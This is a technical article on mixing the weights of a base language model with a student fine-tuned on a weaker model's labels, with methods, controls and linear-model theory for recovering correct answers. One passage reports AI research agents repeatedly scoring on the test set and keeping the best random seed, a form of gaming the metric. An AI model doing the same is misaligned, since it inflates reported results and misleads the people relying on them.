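# Interpolating between a base model and its weak-label fine-tuned version: does the mixture recover the truth?

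## Weak labels, the two models and the path between them

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable AI model on answers from a less capable one. The capable model has already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from large amounts of text or images. Next comes fine-tuning, a shorter stage that adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to one task. The answers used as labels in fine-tuning are normally correct, but here the weaker model supplies them, and some are wrong. Researchers study this setup as a stand-in for a problem they expect later, when people will have to train systems whose work they cannot fully check.

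The fine-tuned model usually ends up better than its supervisor but worse than it would have been with correct labels, partly because it copied some of the supervisor's errors. Because the original pretrained weights still exist, we can average the two sets of weights and measure how many true answers the mixture gets, which takes little compute. Averaging may recover correct answers that were lost by training on the supervisor's errors, or it may just trade skill at the task for the pretrained model's original answers.

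Published accuracy curves for exactly this case are scarce. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the training setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They tried a moving average of the weights during training, which did not help, and they did not report accuracy along the path back to the pretrained model. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) is related because it merges small weight updates learned from weak models' preference signals, but merging several updates differs from partly undoing one. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from mixing after training on correct labels, from training on deliberately corrupted labels, from weak-label training without mixing, and from theory.

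### Three steps and one score

Burns and colleagues first fine-tune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. Its answers to a fresh set of questions are the weak labels. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model, the base model, on those weak labels produces the student. For comparison, Burns and colleagues fine-tune another copy of the base model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the large model could do with perfect supervision.

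The usual score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 1 means the student did as well with weak labels as it would have with correct ones, and 0 means it is no better than its supervisor. In one image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor (AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012) got 56.6% of the test images right. The student got 64.2%, and the same strong network trained on correct labels got 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, so the PGR is 0.415.

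PGR is easy to misread. A smaller student in the same experiment had a PGR of 57.8% with an accuracy of only 60.7%, because its ceiling was 63.7%. More important here, the formula leaves out the base model's zero-shot accuracy (its accuracy before any training on the task), so a student can have a positive PGR and still be less accurate than the model it started from.

### Learning the task or learning the supervisor

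Fine-tuning rewards the student for agreeing with the weak labels, whether or not they are true. A student that learned the real task would be penalised wherever the supervisor was wrong, but it could fit all the labels by learning to predict the supervisor, errors included. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, straightforward fitting should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

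Limited data and training, together with what the network learned in pretraining, hold back the student's imitation of its supervisor. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, explains in Bayesian terms that the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the pretrained model starts with a higher prior on the truth. The forum post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot reproduce the typos and ends up learning something close to the corrected text. The post argues that this protection must eventually fail as the quantity of weak labels and the gap between the models grow.

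In practice, students do copy some of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues found that students' agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy. The two must therefore share some wrong answers, because agreement on correct answers alone can't exceed the supervisor's accuracy. So there are errors for interpolation to undo. A later section covers how students drift toward these errors during training, which is overfitting to the weak labels.

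Moving back toward the base model can undo the errors learned from weak labels only if the base model holds the right answers in some usable form. Burns and colleagues argue that the supervisor mostly needs to draw out what the strong model already knows. As evidence, they report that prompting their largest models with five worked examples came close to fine-tuning on many tasks, without changing the weights. Smaller models did poorly without fine-tuning, so moving back toward the base model should help them less. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops the same idea of latent knowledge mathematically for small two-layer networks.

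The chess results are the clearest sign that fine-tuning can overwrite a useful ability the base model already had. The base models had seen chess games in pretraining, and some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model had solved zero-shot. The synthetic experiments in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) show a related pattern. A student with good pretraining quickly outperformed its supervisor, then fell back toward the supervisor's level with prolonged fine-tuning. A student with poor pretraining never outperformed its supervisor.

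Suppose the student gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and the base model got 8 of those right. If a mixture of the two models regains all 8 and loses 1 answer that the student had right, that counts as recovery. If it loses 8 instead, it has only traded some correct answers for others, and its accuracy is the same as the student's.

### The formula and the procedure

Write θ0 for all the weights of the base model and θ1 for those of the student. The mixture is

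θ(α) = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1

where the mixing weight α runs from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the student). The same thing in another form is θ0 + α(θ1 − θ0): start from the base model and apply a fraction α of the change that fine-tuning made. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, used this formula to make fine-tuned image classifiers more robust to unfamiliar kinds of image, and their name for it, WiSE-FT, has stuck.

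The measurement takes little work once the student exists:

1. Save θ0 just before the first training step, with the output layer that training will use already in place. Save θ1 at the end.
2. For each α on a grid, say 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, average the two saved files number by number and load the result into the same architecture. Nothing needs retraining.
3. Run every mixture on the same test questions, and score it against correct labels that played no part in training. Keep the individual answers as well as the totals, because telling recovery from trade requires them.

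Every number in θ1 must have a counterpart in θ0 for the two to be mixed. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same formula but leaves out two model variants because their added tokens and gates have no pretrained counterpart. Some networks also store running statistics about their inputs, which training updates but are not strictly weights. In *Losing the name before the box* (2026), a study of object detectors, mixing only the weights recovered a good share of the lost ability, and also mixing the stored statistics recovered more.

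Averaging the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version works because fine-tuning tends to stay in the same basin, a region of low error around the starting point, so the straight line between the two models does not pass through a region of high error. This is still a little surprising, because neural networks are not linear in their weights. When two networks start from separate random weights, the model halfway between them is typically no better than guessing.

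### The output layer at α = 0

Language models produce a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For a yes-or-no task, researchers often replace that output layer with a small new one, the classification head, which produces one score per class. If the new head starts with random weights, the model at α = 0 scores about 50% on a balanced two-way task, however much the pretrained network has learned. The accuracy curve then climbs steeply from a starting point that understates what the base model has learned, and almost any mixture looks like an improvement on the straight line between the ends.

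Burns and colleagues avoided this in their language tasks by copying the output weights of the tokens "0" and "1" into the new head. At α = 0 the head then measures how strongly the base model favours one token over the other, which is a valid zero-shot answer if the prompt asks for a 0 or a 1, as the prompts in their zero-shot tests did. A fair path needs such a prompt at every α, and preferably during fine-tuning as well, because otherwise the base model's input doesn't specify the answer format.

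The other two tasks differ on this point. In chess, the model writes out a move using its ordinary output layer, so there is no new head and the model at α = 0 can already play chess. In reward modelling, where the model scores a chatbot's replies by how much people would prefer them, the head started from the output weights of an arbitrary token. The score at α = 0 is therefore unrelated to preference, and a curve that starts there doesn't show what the base model knew.

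The simplified code for OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which comes with a warning that its settings differ from the paper's, contains a subtler version of the trap. It sets the new head's weights to zero and gives it no constant term, so at α = 0 both classes get the same score on every question. At any α above zero, the head's weights are α times the trained ones. This scales both scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is larger. Accuracy would therefore jump as soon as α rises above zero, to whatever the trained head achieves on an almost unchanged network. Someone plotting that curve might credit the jump to the base model's knowledge, although the head producing the answers was fitted to weak labels.

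### Scaling an adapter

Many students never get a full set of new weights. EleutherAI, for example, fine-tuned its students with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each large weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the update. In the notation of NVIDIA's *LoRA Fine-Tuning*, the layer computes

y = Wx + s·BAx

where s is a fixed scale. With the adapter at zero, the layer is exactly the base model's, so the path needs no second file of weights. The mixture's matrix is W + α·s·BA.

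Multiplying both A and B by α scales their product by α², so a run labelled α = 0.5 is actually at 0.25. The error is hard to notice because both ends of the curve are still correct, but a peak that lies a quarter of the way along the path would appear at the halfway point. Scaling the product, or only one of the two factors, avoids the error.

Existing software can do this. Hugging Face's *Helper methods* describes a function that temporarily multiplies an adapter's scale by one number, and states that a multiplier between 0 and 1 is strictly equivalent to WiSE-FT. General merging tools need more care. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* distinguishes a "linear" option, which works on A and B separately, from an "svd" option, which works on their product. The name alpha can also cause confusion, because LoRA uses it for a setting that goes into the fixed scale s and is unrelated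 to the mixing weight.

The two traps can also occur together. Rescaling the adapter changes only the adapter, so a new classification head trained in full alongside it keeps its final weights along the whole path unless they are interpolated separately.

### Four shapes of the accuracy curve

The baseline for any curve is the endpoint line, the straight line between the two models' accuracies. You can reach this line without mixing weights by answering each question with the student with probability α and with the base model otherwise. The invented figures below illustrate four curve shapes, using true accuracy in percent, for a base model at 70 and a student at 80.

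| Shape | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 70 | 76 | 79 | 79.8 | 80 |
| Straight line | 70 | 72.5 | 75 | 77.5 | 80 |
| Interior peak | 70 | 77 | 82 | 83 | 80 |
| Dip | 70 | 62 | 58 | 69 | 80 |

If accuracy rises steadily from the base model to the student, the student is the best model on the path. The skill it gained adds more accuracy than its copied errors remove, so moving back toward the base model lowers accuracy overall. The curve can still bend well above the straight line between the endpoints. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a comparison of merging methods, accuracy went from 72.9% at the released weights to 92.6% after fine-tuning. The halfway model reached nearly 90%, 6.9 points above the line, so most of the gain came in the first half of the path. With weak labels, a curve like that would be a reason to examine the second half more closely,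 since the weights keep changing there while accuracy on the true labels improves little.

If accuracy follows a straight line as the mixing weight changes, the mixture does no better than a weighted coin toss between the two models. This suggests a trade in which the mixture regains correct answers from the base model but loses, on average, as many of the fine-tuned model's correct answers for each one regained as the coin toss would.

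In the hopeful case, the path has an interior peak, where the copied errors have faded but the skill has not. If the student is the better endpoint, recovery must produce a peak, because a mixture that regains correct answers while losing few scores above the student. But a peak does not prove recovery. Wortsman and colleagues found peaks after training on correct labels, and *BUMP* (2026) reports them between pairs of trained image classifiers, with no weak supervisor involved. The gain disappeared when one network of each pair was replaced with a scrambled version equally far away. Averaging two trained networks can evidently help for other reasons, so a peak on weak labels needs further tests before it counts as recovery. Where the base model is the better endpoint, as in some of the chess runs, beating the student proves little, and the mixture has to beat the base model too.

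A dip, where mixtures perform worse than either model, would mean that the two models solve the task in ways that can't be combined by averaging their weights. This is normal for networks trained from separate random starts but unexpected for a base model and its fine-tuned version. Very heavy fine-tuning might conceivably cause a dip, but a mismatched head or a set of unmixed statistics is a more likely cause, and both are quick to check.

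## How to tell recovery from trade, and how to choose the mixture

A mixture's total accuracy counts right answers without recording which questions they belong to, so recovery and trade can produce the same number.

This example uses an invented test of 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers. The weak supervisor is right on 700 and wrong on 300. The table shows the number of correct answers in each group for the base model, the student and two possible results for a mixture at α = 0.6. The last column shows how often each model agrees with the supervisor, which matters later for choosing α.

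| | Supervisor right (700) | Supervisor wrong (300) | Total correct | Agrees with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 500 | 150 | 650 | 650 |
| Student | 670 | 60 | 730 | 910 |
| Endpoint line at α = 0.6 | 602 | 96 | 698 | 806 |
| Mixture showing recovery | 660 | 130 | 790 | 830 |
| Mixture showing trade | 590 | 120 | 710 | 770 |

The mixture that scores 790 shows recovery. Compared with the student, it gains 70 correct answers on questions the supervisor got wrong and loses 10 on questions the supervisor got right. The mixture that scores 710 gains nearly as many, 60, but loses 80. This is a trade, and it leaves the mixture 20 below the student. It is still 12 above the endpoint line, so anyone who reported only that the curve lies above the line would count it as a success. That margin is also small, since the standard error of a score near 710 on 1,000 questions is about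 14.

Even a total of 790 would not be enough to show recovery without the two columns. If it consisted of 695 and 95, over 40% of the improvement over the student would come from questions where the supervisor had made no error. That looks more like the general benefit of averaging that Wortsman and colleagues found with correct labels.

### Accuracy where the supervisor was right and where it was wrong

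It is therefore most useful to report accuracy at every α separately for the questions the supervisor got right and the questions it got wrong. This requires both the supervisor's answers and the correct answers to the test questions. Burns and colleagues saved both and split student-supervisor agreement in the same way. When they added a training term that rewards the student for trusting its own confident answers, agreement fell mainly on the questions the supervisor had got wrong. A successful mixture should also reduce agreement mainly on those questions.

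The changes in each column are net. A fall from 670 to 660 could mean 10 answers lost, or 40 lost and 30 gained, and the saved individual answers show which. If many answers are lost and gained but the total barely changes, that suggests the mixture is unstable near its decision boundary, even if the totals look like clean recovery.

A gain in the column for the supervisor's errors also means little until you check for losses in the other column. The student gets only 60 of those 300 questions right, far below the 150 expected from coin flips, because it has learned to copy its supervisor's errors. Anything that makes its answers more random will raise that score. Replacing two thirds of the student's answers with coin flips would raise it to 120, the same as the trade mixture, but would cut the other column from 670 to about 457.

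For the same reason, the base model's 150 out of 300 doesn't show that it knew those answers. It may have been guessing, or it may have known some of them and shared the supervisor's mistakes on others. If it knows some of the answers, it should be right well over half the time on the questions in this group where it is most confident. If it isn't, the mixture has only stopped copying the supervisor's errors, which is still useful but can't raise accuracy much above chance on those questions.

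### Controls

Each control rules out a simpler explanation for a good result. The first compares the mixtures with the base model and the student, using the same questions, prompt and output layer, to check that neither model alone is a better choice. The 710 mixture fails this check. Comparing the mixtures with the endpoint line then rules out gains that random switching between the two models would match. This test is easy to pass when one model is much worse than the other, because most of the line is then far below the better model's score.

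Next is a mixture of the two models' answers. Run both models on each question and average their output probabilities:

p(α) = (1 − α)p0 + αp1

where p0 and p1 are the probabilities from the base model and the student. If this scores as well as the mixture of weights, then the gain comes from consulting both models, and nothing follows about where in the weights the supervisor's errors are stored. It would still be recovery if the two columns show it. Wortsman and colleagues made this comparison with CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to captions. Both kinds of mixing gave a favourable trend, but mixing outputs took twice the compute because both models had to run. (The two are identical in one special case, which the theory section covers.) The same α can mean different things for weights and outputs, so the fair comparison is between whole curves.

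Comparing the mixture with an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the student saved partway through training, tests whether mixing does anything that stopping sooner would not. The checkpoint should fit the weak labels as well as the mixture does. In the example, the recovery mixture agrees with the supervisor on 83% of questions, so the checkpoint should too. If that checkpoint also gets 790 questions right, interpolation has only reproduced early stopping. Wortsman and colleagues found that stopping early, training for fewer epochs and lowering the learning rate all gave results below the curve for mixtures, but their labels were correct. Early stopping should compare better with mixing when the labels are weak, because students often learn the task first and the supervisor's errors afterwards.

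Averaging the weights during training is closely related to mixing. Suppose a moving average starts at the base model's weights and keeps a fraction β of its old value at each step. Wortsman and colleagues show that after T steps this equals a mixture of the base model with an average of the later weights, with mixing weight α = 1 − β^T. With β = 0.999, α is about 0.63 after 1,000 steps and almost 1 after 10,000. The moving average that Burns and colleagues tried without success may therefore have contained almost nothing of the base model, so we can't tell from their result whether a mixture with a substantial share of it would help.

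The last control concerns the decision threshold, the score above which a model answers yes. Suppose the answer to half of 1,000 questions is yes, and a student has learned its supervisor's bias toward yes. The student answers yes 650 times and is right on 750 questions. If its threshold were moved so that it answered yes 500 times, it might be right on 800, with no change to its weights. A mixture that scores 780 at the ordinary threshold would then look like an improvement on 750, even though moving the student's threshold would gain more. Splitting the results by whether the supervisor was right doesn't reveal this problem. A supervisor that overuses yes makes most of its errors on questions whose answer is no, so a mixture that simply answers yes less often gains on the questions the supervisor got wrong, which is where recovery should appear.

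The remedy is to reset the threshold at every α, including both endpoints, so that each model gives both answers equally often (or in the known proportions, if the test isn't balanced). Burns and colleagues did something similar during training, where they set the threshold in the term that rewarded confident answers so that exactly half of each batch counted as positive. This usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few settings, so the control is worthwhile. If the true proportions are unknown, the supervisor's labels are a poor guide to them because they carry the same bias. It is then better to report how often a random question whose true answer is yes scores higher than a random one whose true answer is no, which requires no threshold. Chess has no such threshold, and neither does reward modelling as Burns and colleagues set it up, where one head scores both replies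 and the higher-scoring reply is chosen.

### Why neither true nor weak test labels can choose α

All of this assumes that correct labels are available for measuring the curve. Weak-to-strong training is meant to imitate a situation where few correct labels are available, but someone still has to choose α.

Studies of interpolation often use the test answers to choose the mixing weight. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which adapts an image-and-text model to searching fashion catalogues, tries ten values, selects one on the evaluation benchmarks and calls this standard practice. It argues that choosing a single number between two fixed endpoints leaves little room for overfitting, which is reasonable as far as sampling noise goes. With weak labels, though, this method requires true answers, and weak supervision is needed because those are missing. Burns and colleagues likewise describe early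 stopping on true labels as cheating, and use the result only to show how much room for improvement exists.

Choosing α with the test labels can greatly inflate the gain from mixing, even when all the training labels are correct. *DaWin* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, on five sets of less familiar images. The base model averaged 48.5% on these and the fine-tuned model 47.9%. A mixture with α chosen on held-out ImageNet photographs averaged 51.0%. Choosing α separately for each test set, using that set's true labels, raised this to 55.0%. That is 6.5 points above the base model, but 4 of those points depended on using the test labels. A peak chosen this way is an upper bound on what interpolation can do, and papers should label it as one.

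Repeated scoring can unintentionally turn a test set into a selection set. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents invent weak-to-strong training methods and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next one. A sweep over α involves far fewer choices, but it becomes the same procedure when combined with a sweep over seeds, checkpoints and prompts.

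The obvious substitute is to hold back some weakly labelled questions and choose the α that agrees with them best. Whether this works depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. Let ε be the supervisor's error rate, r a model's accuracy where the supervisor is right, and w its accuracy where the supervisor is wrong. With two possible answers per question,

true accuracy = (1 − ε)r + εw

agreement with weak labels = (1 − ε)r + ε(1 − w)

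The first term is the same in both, but the second has the opposite sign, so each supervisor error that a mixture corrects adds one to its true score and subtracts one from its weak score. In the example, agreement with the weak labels is 910 for the student, 830 for the recovery mixture, 770 for the trade mixture and 650 for the base model. Validation on weak labels would therefore choose α = 1 and reject the mixture that gets 60 more questions right.

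This bias disappears if the supervisor's errors are random. The student then can't predict them on new questions, so r and w both equal the model's overall accuracy a, and agreement becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)a. As long as the supervisor is right more than half the time, agreement rises with true accuracy, so weak labels rank the mixtures correctly apart from sampling noise. But there is also least to recover in this case, because the student doesn't learn random errors.

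Burns and colleagues tested two extremes of supervisor error on the same science questions. When students could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, they barely improved on it and agreed with it far more often than it was right. When the researchers replaced those errors with random flips at the same rate, students became much more accurate than their labels. Errors from a real weaker model fall somewhere between these extremes. On language tasks, using weak labels to decide when to stop training left students about 10 points lower in performance gap recovered (PGR) than using true labels.

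Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested this kind of selection more broadly. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on eight datasets with weak labels from sources such as keyword rules. They chose training settings using correctly labelled questions, using weakly labelled ones, or at random. The settings chosen on weak labels did no better than the random ones, and the resulting models barely outperformed the weak labels. The study did not test interpolation, but α would be one more setting chosen in the same way.

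### A fixed value or a few trusted labels

The simplest alternative is to fix α in advance. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing else is known, because it was close to the best value on average in their image experiments. A fixed value cannot be tuned to the test set and takes no extra work to choose. However, its effect depends on how far fine-tuning moved the model. A student trained for ten times as long may have moved much further from the base model, and mixing at 0.5 could still leave most of the supervisor's errors in place.

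The best α also varies between test sets for a single pair of models. In the Wortsman results, the best α for one CLIP model was about 0.7 on ImageNet photographs, but 0.25 to 0.3 on photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. With only one training example per class, mixtures close to the base model did best, and the best α rose with more examples. If weak labels act like a smaller number of good ones, the best α should be lower with weak labels than with correct ones. That is a guess by analogy, and no published study appears to have tested an α of 0.5 on students trained by a weaker model.

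The most direct method is to test the mixtures on a small set of trusted labels. Zhu and colleagues found that, for choosing training settings, the benefit of adding correctly labelled examples usually levelled off at around 30 per class. Choosing α is easier than choosing a whole set of training settings, but neighbouring mixtures give nearly the same answers, so a small set can separate only mixtures whose α values are far apart. On 60 random questions from the example, the student and the recovery mixture might differ on only about five. Labelling only questions on which the mixtures disagree helps, because a question they all answer alike cannot affect their ranking. The base model and the student in the example disagree on at least 260 of the 1,000 questions, so labelling 60 of those could be as informative as labelling as many as 230 chosen at random.

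Which questions get trusted labels matters as much as how many do. People can check easy questions more readily, and the supervisor tends to get those right. A trusted set of only questions the supervisor gets right would measure only the first column of the table, and the student would score highest. The recovery mixture would beat the student if just 6% of the trusted questions were supervisor errors. But if supervisor errors made up more than about 36% of the trusted set, compared with 30% of the full test, the trade mixture would wrongly beat the student too.

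Trusted labels may be more useful for training than for choosing the mixture. Zhu and colleagues found that, with more than about ten correctly labeled examples per class, fine-tuning directly on them usually did better than using them to tune a sophisticated weak-label method. Training first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones was a strong baseline even with five per class. A mixture chosen with trusted labels should therefore be compared with a student trained on those same labels. A trusted set can also be used to estimate how large a correction the weights need, as a later section describes.

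Trusted labels from other tasks may also help. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a strong model on separate, correctly labelled datasets to predict whether it could answer a question. When the predicted score was above 0.8, they trained the student on the strong model's own answer. Otherwise, they used a smoothed version of the weak label. On science questions with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, accuracy rose from 88.1% with ordinary weak-label training to 90.6%. It reached 89.9% without the predictor, so only part of the gain came from the predictor. The approach suggests varying α by question instead of using a single value for the whole test, leaning towards the base model only on questions it is likely to answer correctly. Lang and colleagues did not interpolate weights, so this remains untested.

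### Signals that need no labels

If a model knows an answer, it should give the same answer when someone rewords the question. Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, turned this into a way of choosing checkpoints without labels. Plain agreement between wordings would reward a model that says yes to everything, so they used a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

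κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here P is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer, and Pe is the share that would if the model answered at random but used each label as often as it does now. A model that answers yes at random 95% of the time gives the same answer on 90.5% of pairs, but its kappa is zero.

Zhou and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to answer consistently, without using labels, and used kappa to choose a checkpoint. On most of 11 datasets the chosen checkpoint was close to the best one. On WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3% at the chosen checkpoint, although an earlier checkpoint had beaten the starting model. Choosing α would be a harder test of kappa, because it would mean using kappa to compare models along the whole path. Between the starting model and the chosen checkpoint, kappa and accuracy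 moved in opposite directions on five of the 11 datasets, though on two of those accuracy changed by only about a point. Training for consistency may have made kappa less informative than it would be along an ordinary path.

The more basic problem is that a model can be consistently wrong. A student that has learned a supervisor's rule of thumb will often apply it however the question is worded, so rewording can expose errors that depend on wording but will miss errors of substance. Burns and colleagues trained a student with an added penalty when its answers to the original and reworded question differed, and saw no improvement on the language tasks they tested.

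Confidence is easier to measure, since it takes only one wording. Oh and colleagues computed the entropy of each model's output, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, and gave more weight to the more certain model for each image. This raised accuracy on unfamiliar images by 4.5% over the strongest competing method. It worked because certainty tracked correctness in both models. After fine-tuning on weak labels, the student's certainty could stop tracking correctness, because the student may be most certain where it has thoroughly learned a supervisor error. The rule would then favour the student where the base model is most needed.

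*SVL-Adapter* (2022) uses a simpler rule for mixing outputs, setting the base model's share to its average confidence on the test images. This avoids relying on the student's confidence. The rule would need adjusting for yes-or-no tasks, where the base model's confidence in its preferred answer is never below 50%, so the student could never get more than half the weight.

When a question asks which of two replies is better, we can also check a model's answers by swapping the order of the replies. If the model gives the first reply a 70% chance of being better, it should still give that reply 70% after the swap. One method found by Wen and colleagues' agents uses this check. It makes small random changes to the student's adapter, scores them on 200 unlabelled training questions, and moves towards changes that make the answers both confident and independent of order. The full method reached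 a PGR of 0.93 on chat preferences, against 0.23 for the best method the researchers had tuned by hand.

This is the closest evidence that a label-free signal can guide the weights of a student trained on weak labels, and a single mixing weight is far easier to search than an adapter. But the method also filtered its training data and combined 16 models, and the agents had unlimited access to test scores, so it's unclear how much order consistency contributed. Another of the agents' methods, which relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, carried over from chat to mathematics but failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker. Any rule for α that relies on the base model is likely to fail on tasks where that model is similarly weak.

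## Theory: when a mixture can be more accurate than both models

No published theorem appears to cover mixing a pretrained model with a version of itself fine-tuned on weak labels. For a linear model, though, a few lines of algebra give the exact best mixture, which depends on the size of each model's error and how much the two errors overlap. Several existing theorems on weak-to-strong training help predict that overlap.

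### The best mixture in a linear model

Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of the input's features, w·x, and the true answer is w*·x for some unknown weights w*. Let a = w0 − w* be the base model's error in its weights and b = w1 − w* the student's. On an input x the base model misses the truth by a·x, so its mean squared error is

‖a‖² = average of (a·x)² = aᵀΣa

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, with features centred on zero. On this measure a wrong weight counts only as much as it changes the output on real inputs. The overlap between the two models' errors is

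⟨a,b⟩ = average of (a·x)(b·x) = aᵀΣb

The overlap is positive if the two models tend to err in the same direction on the same questions, zero if their errors are unrelated, and negative if they tend to err in opposite directions.

A mixture with weights (1 − α)w0 + αw1 has the error (1 − α)a + αb. Its mean squared error is therefore

E(α) = (1 − α)²‖a‖² + 2α(1 − α)⟨a,b⟩ + α²‖b‖²

This is a parabola in α, and setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

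α* = (‖a‖² − ⟨a,b⟩) / ‖a − b‖²

A mixture beats both models only if α* is strictly between 0 and 1. α* is above 0 only if the overlap is smaller than ‖a‖². The remaining share, 1 − α*, equals (‖b‖² − ⟨a,b⟩) / ‖a − b‖², so α* is below 1 only if the overlap is also smaller than ‖b‖². The table shows the results for a base model with squared error 4 and a student with squared error 1.

| Overlap ⟨a,b⟩ | α* | Squared error at α* | Best model on the path |
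|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.71 | 0.43 | mixture |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | mixture |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | student |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.875 | student |

When the two models' errors are unrelated, giving the base model a fifth of the weight lowers the error from the student's 1 to 0.8, even though the base model's own error is four times the student's. At an overlap of 1, mixing no longer improves on the student. At an overlap of 1.5, the best point is at α = 1.25, which is further from the base model than the student is, so any move from the student back toward the base model increases the error.

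The condition is easier to judge as a correlation. Dividing the overlap by the product of the two root-mean-square errors (2 and 1 here) gives the correlation between the models' errors, which has to be below ‖b‖/‖a‖, or 0.5 here, for a mixture to beat both models. The worse the base model is compared with the student, the lower the correlation has to be. If the two models are equally good, any correlation below 1 is enough, but if the base model's typical error is ten times the student's, the correlation has to be below 0.1.

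The algebra also shows how little it means to beat the endpoint line. Rearranging E(α) gives

E(α) = (1 − α)‖a‖² + α‖b‖² − α(1 − α)‖a − b‖²

The first two terms are the endpoint line for squared error, and the last is never positive. So every mixture of two linear models that give different outputs has a lower error than the line. With an overlap of 1.5, the halfway mixture's error is 2.0, which is below the line's 2.5 but still twice the student's error.

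### What the overlap depends on

The overlap depends partly on how long training lasted. Let c be the supervisor's error, and suppose for now that the student could copy the supervisor exactly. If training moves the student a fraction s of the way from the base model to the supervisor, then b = (1 − s)a + sc. When a and c are unrelated, the overlap is (1 − s)‖a‖². A student that trained only briefly still has much of the base model's error, and mixing it with the base model puts more of that error back.

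The last row of the table fits this description, with a student that stopped 62.5% of the way to a supervisor with squared error 1.12. The ideal stopping point was 78% of the way, which corresponds to α = 1.25. The row with zero overlap fits a student that went all the way to a supervisor with squared error 1. So interpolation should help students that trained too long and hurt those that stopped too soon.

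The other influence is which of the supervisor's errors the student can express at all. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result about this for regression, where the model predicts a number and training minimises squared error. They assume that:

- the student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and learns only a function on top of it, from a convex set (one that contains every average of its members, as the set of linear output layers does)
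- the student finds the function in that set closest to the supervisor's predictions
- the true answer is also in the set.

Under these assumptions,

student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − misfit

where the misfit is the mean squared difference between the student and the supervisor. The proof is geometric. The student is the projection of the supervisor onto a convex set that contains the truth, so the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. Pythagoras's theorem, in its inequality form, then gives the result. Whatever the student fails to copy was error.

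With a linear output layer, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the inequality becomes an equality. The student's error b is then the part of the supervisor's error that the student's representation can express, and the misfit is the rest. If the base model uses the same representation, the overlap ⟨a,b⟩ equals the average product of the base model's errors and the supervisor's. Moving a fully trained student back toward the base model therefore helps if that average product is smaller than the supervisor's squared error minus the misfit. The misfit theorem describes the error that training removes before interpolation starts. For example, if the supervisor's squared error is 1.5 and the misfit is 0.5, training alone brings the error down to 1, and interpolation can lower it further only if the average product is below 1.

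Charikar and colleagues relax the assumptions in a second theorem, which adds error terms that vanish as the representation improves and the number of weak labels grows. These terms can be large. In one of their tests, a large pretrained chemistry model learned to predict the solubility of molecules using labels from much smaller supervisor models. Subtracting the misfit from one supervisor's error gave −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, while the student's true error was 1.39. But in their synthetic tests, the gain was close to the misfit, even when they broke the convexity assumption by putting a nonlinear function after the output layer.

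### Mixing weights and mixing logits

When the output is linear in the weights, mixing weights and mixing outputs are the same operation:

((1 − α)w0 + αw1)·x = (1 − α)(w0·x) + α(w1·x)

For a classifier, the outputs in this formula are the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Averaging the probabilities instead can give a different answer. For example, if the base model gives "yes" a 99.9% chance, the student gives it 15%, and α is 0.75, the averaged logits correspond to a 60% chance of "yes", but the averaged probabilities come to 36%. Averaging logits gives a very confident model more influence than averaging probabilities does, which is useful if the base model is confident because it knows the answer and harmful if it is overconfident.

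The weight mixture's logit equals the averaged logit exactly if training changes only a linear output layer. In a deep network, the two are approximately equal if fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the output changes almost in proportion to α. To second order, the gap between them (the mixture's logit minus the averaged logit) is −½α(1 − α)h, where h is the logit's curvature along the path between the two models. This approximate gap is zero at α = 0 and α = 1, and largest in size at α = ½.

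Fine-tuning tends to make small changes to a model's weights. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, fine-tuned an image classifier on seven datasets and found that each layer moved only a short distance relative to its pretrained weights, with the top layers moving furthest. This makes the linear approximation plausible but doesn't establish it, because logits can change nonlinearly even over a short distance. Comparing the weight mixture's logits with the endpoints' averaged logits would test the approximation directly, and takes one extra run of each endpoint.

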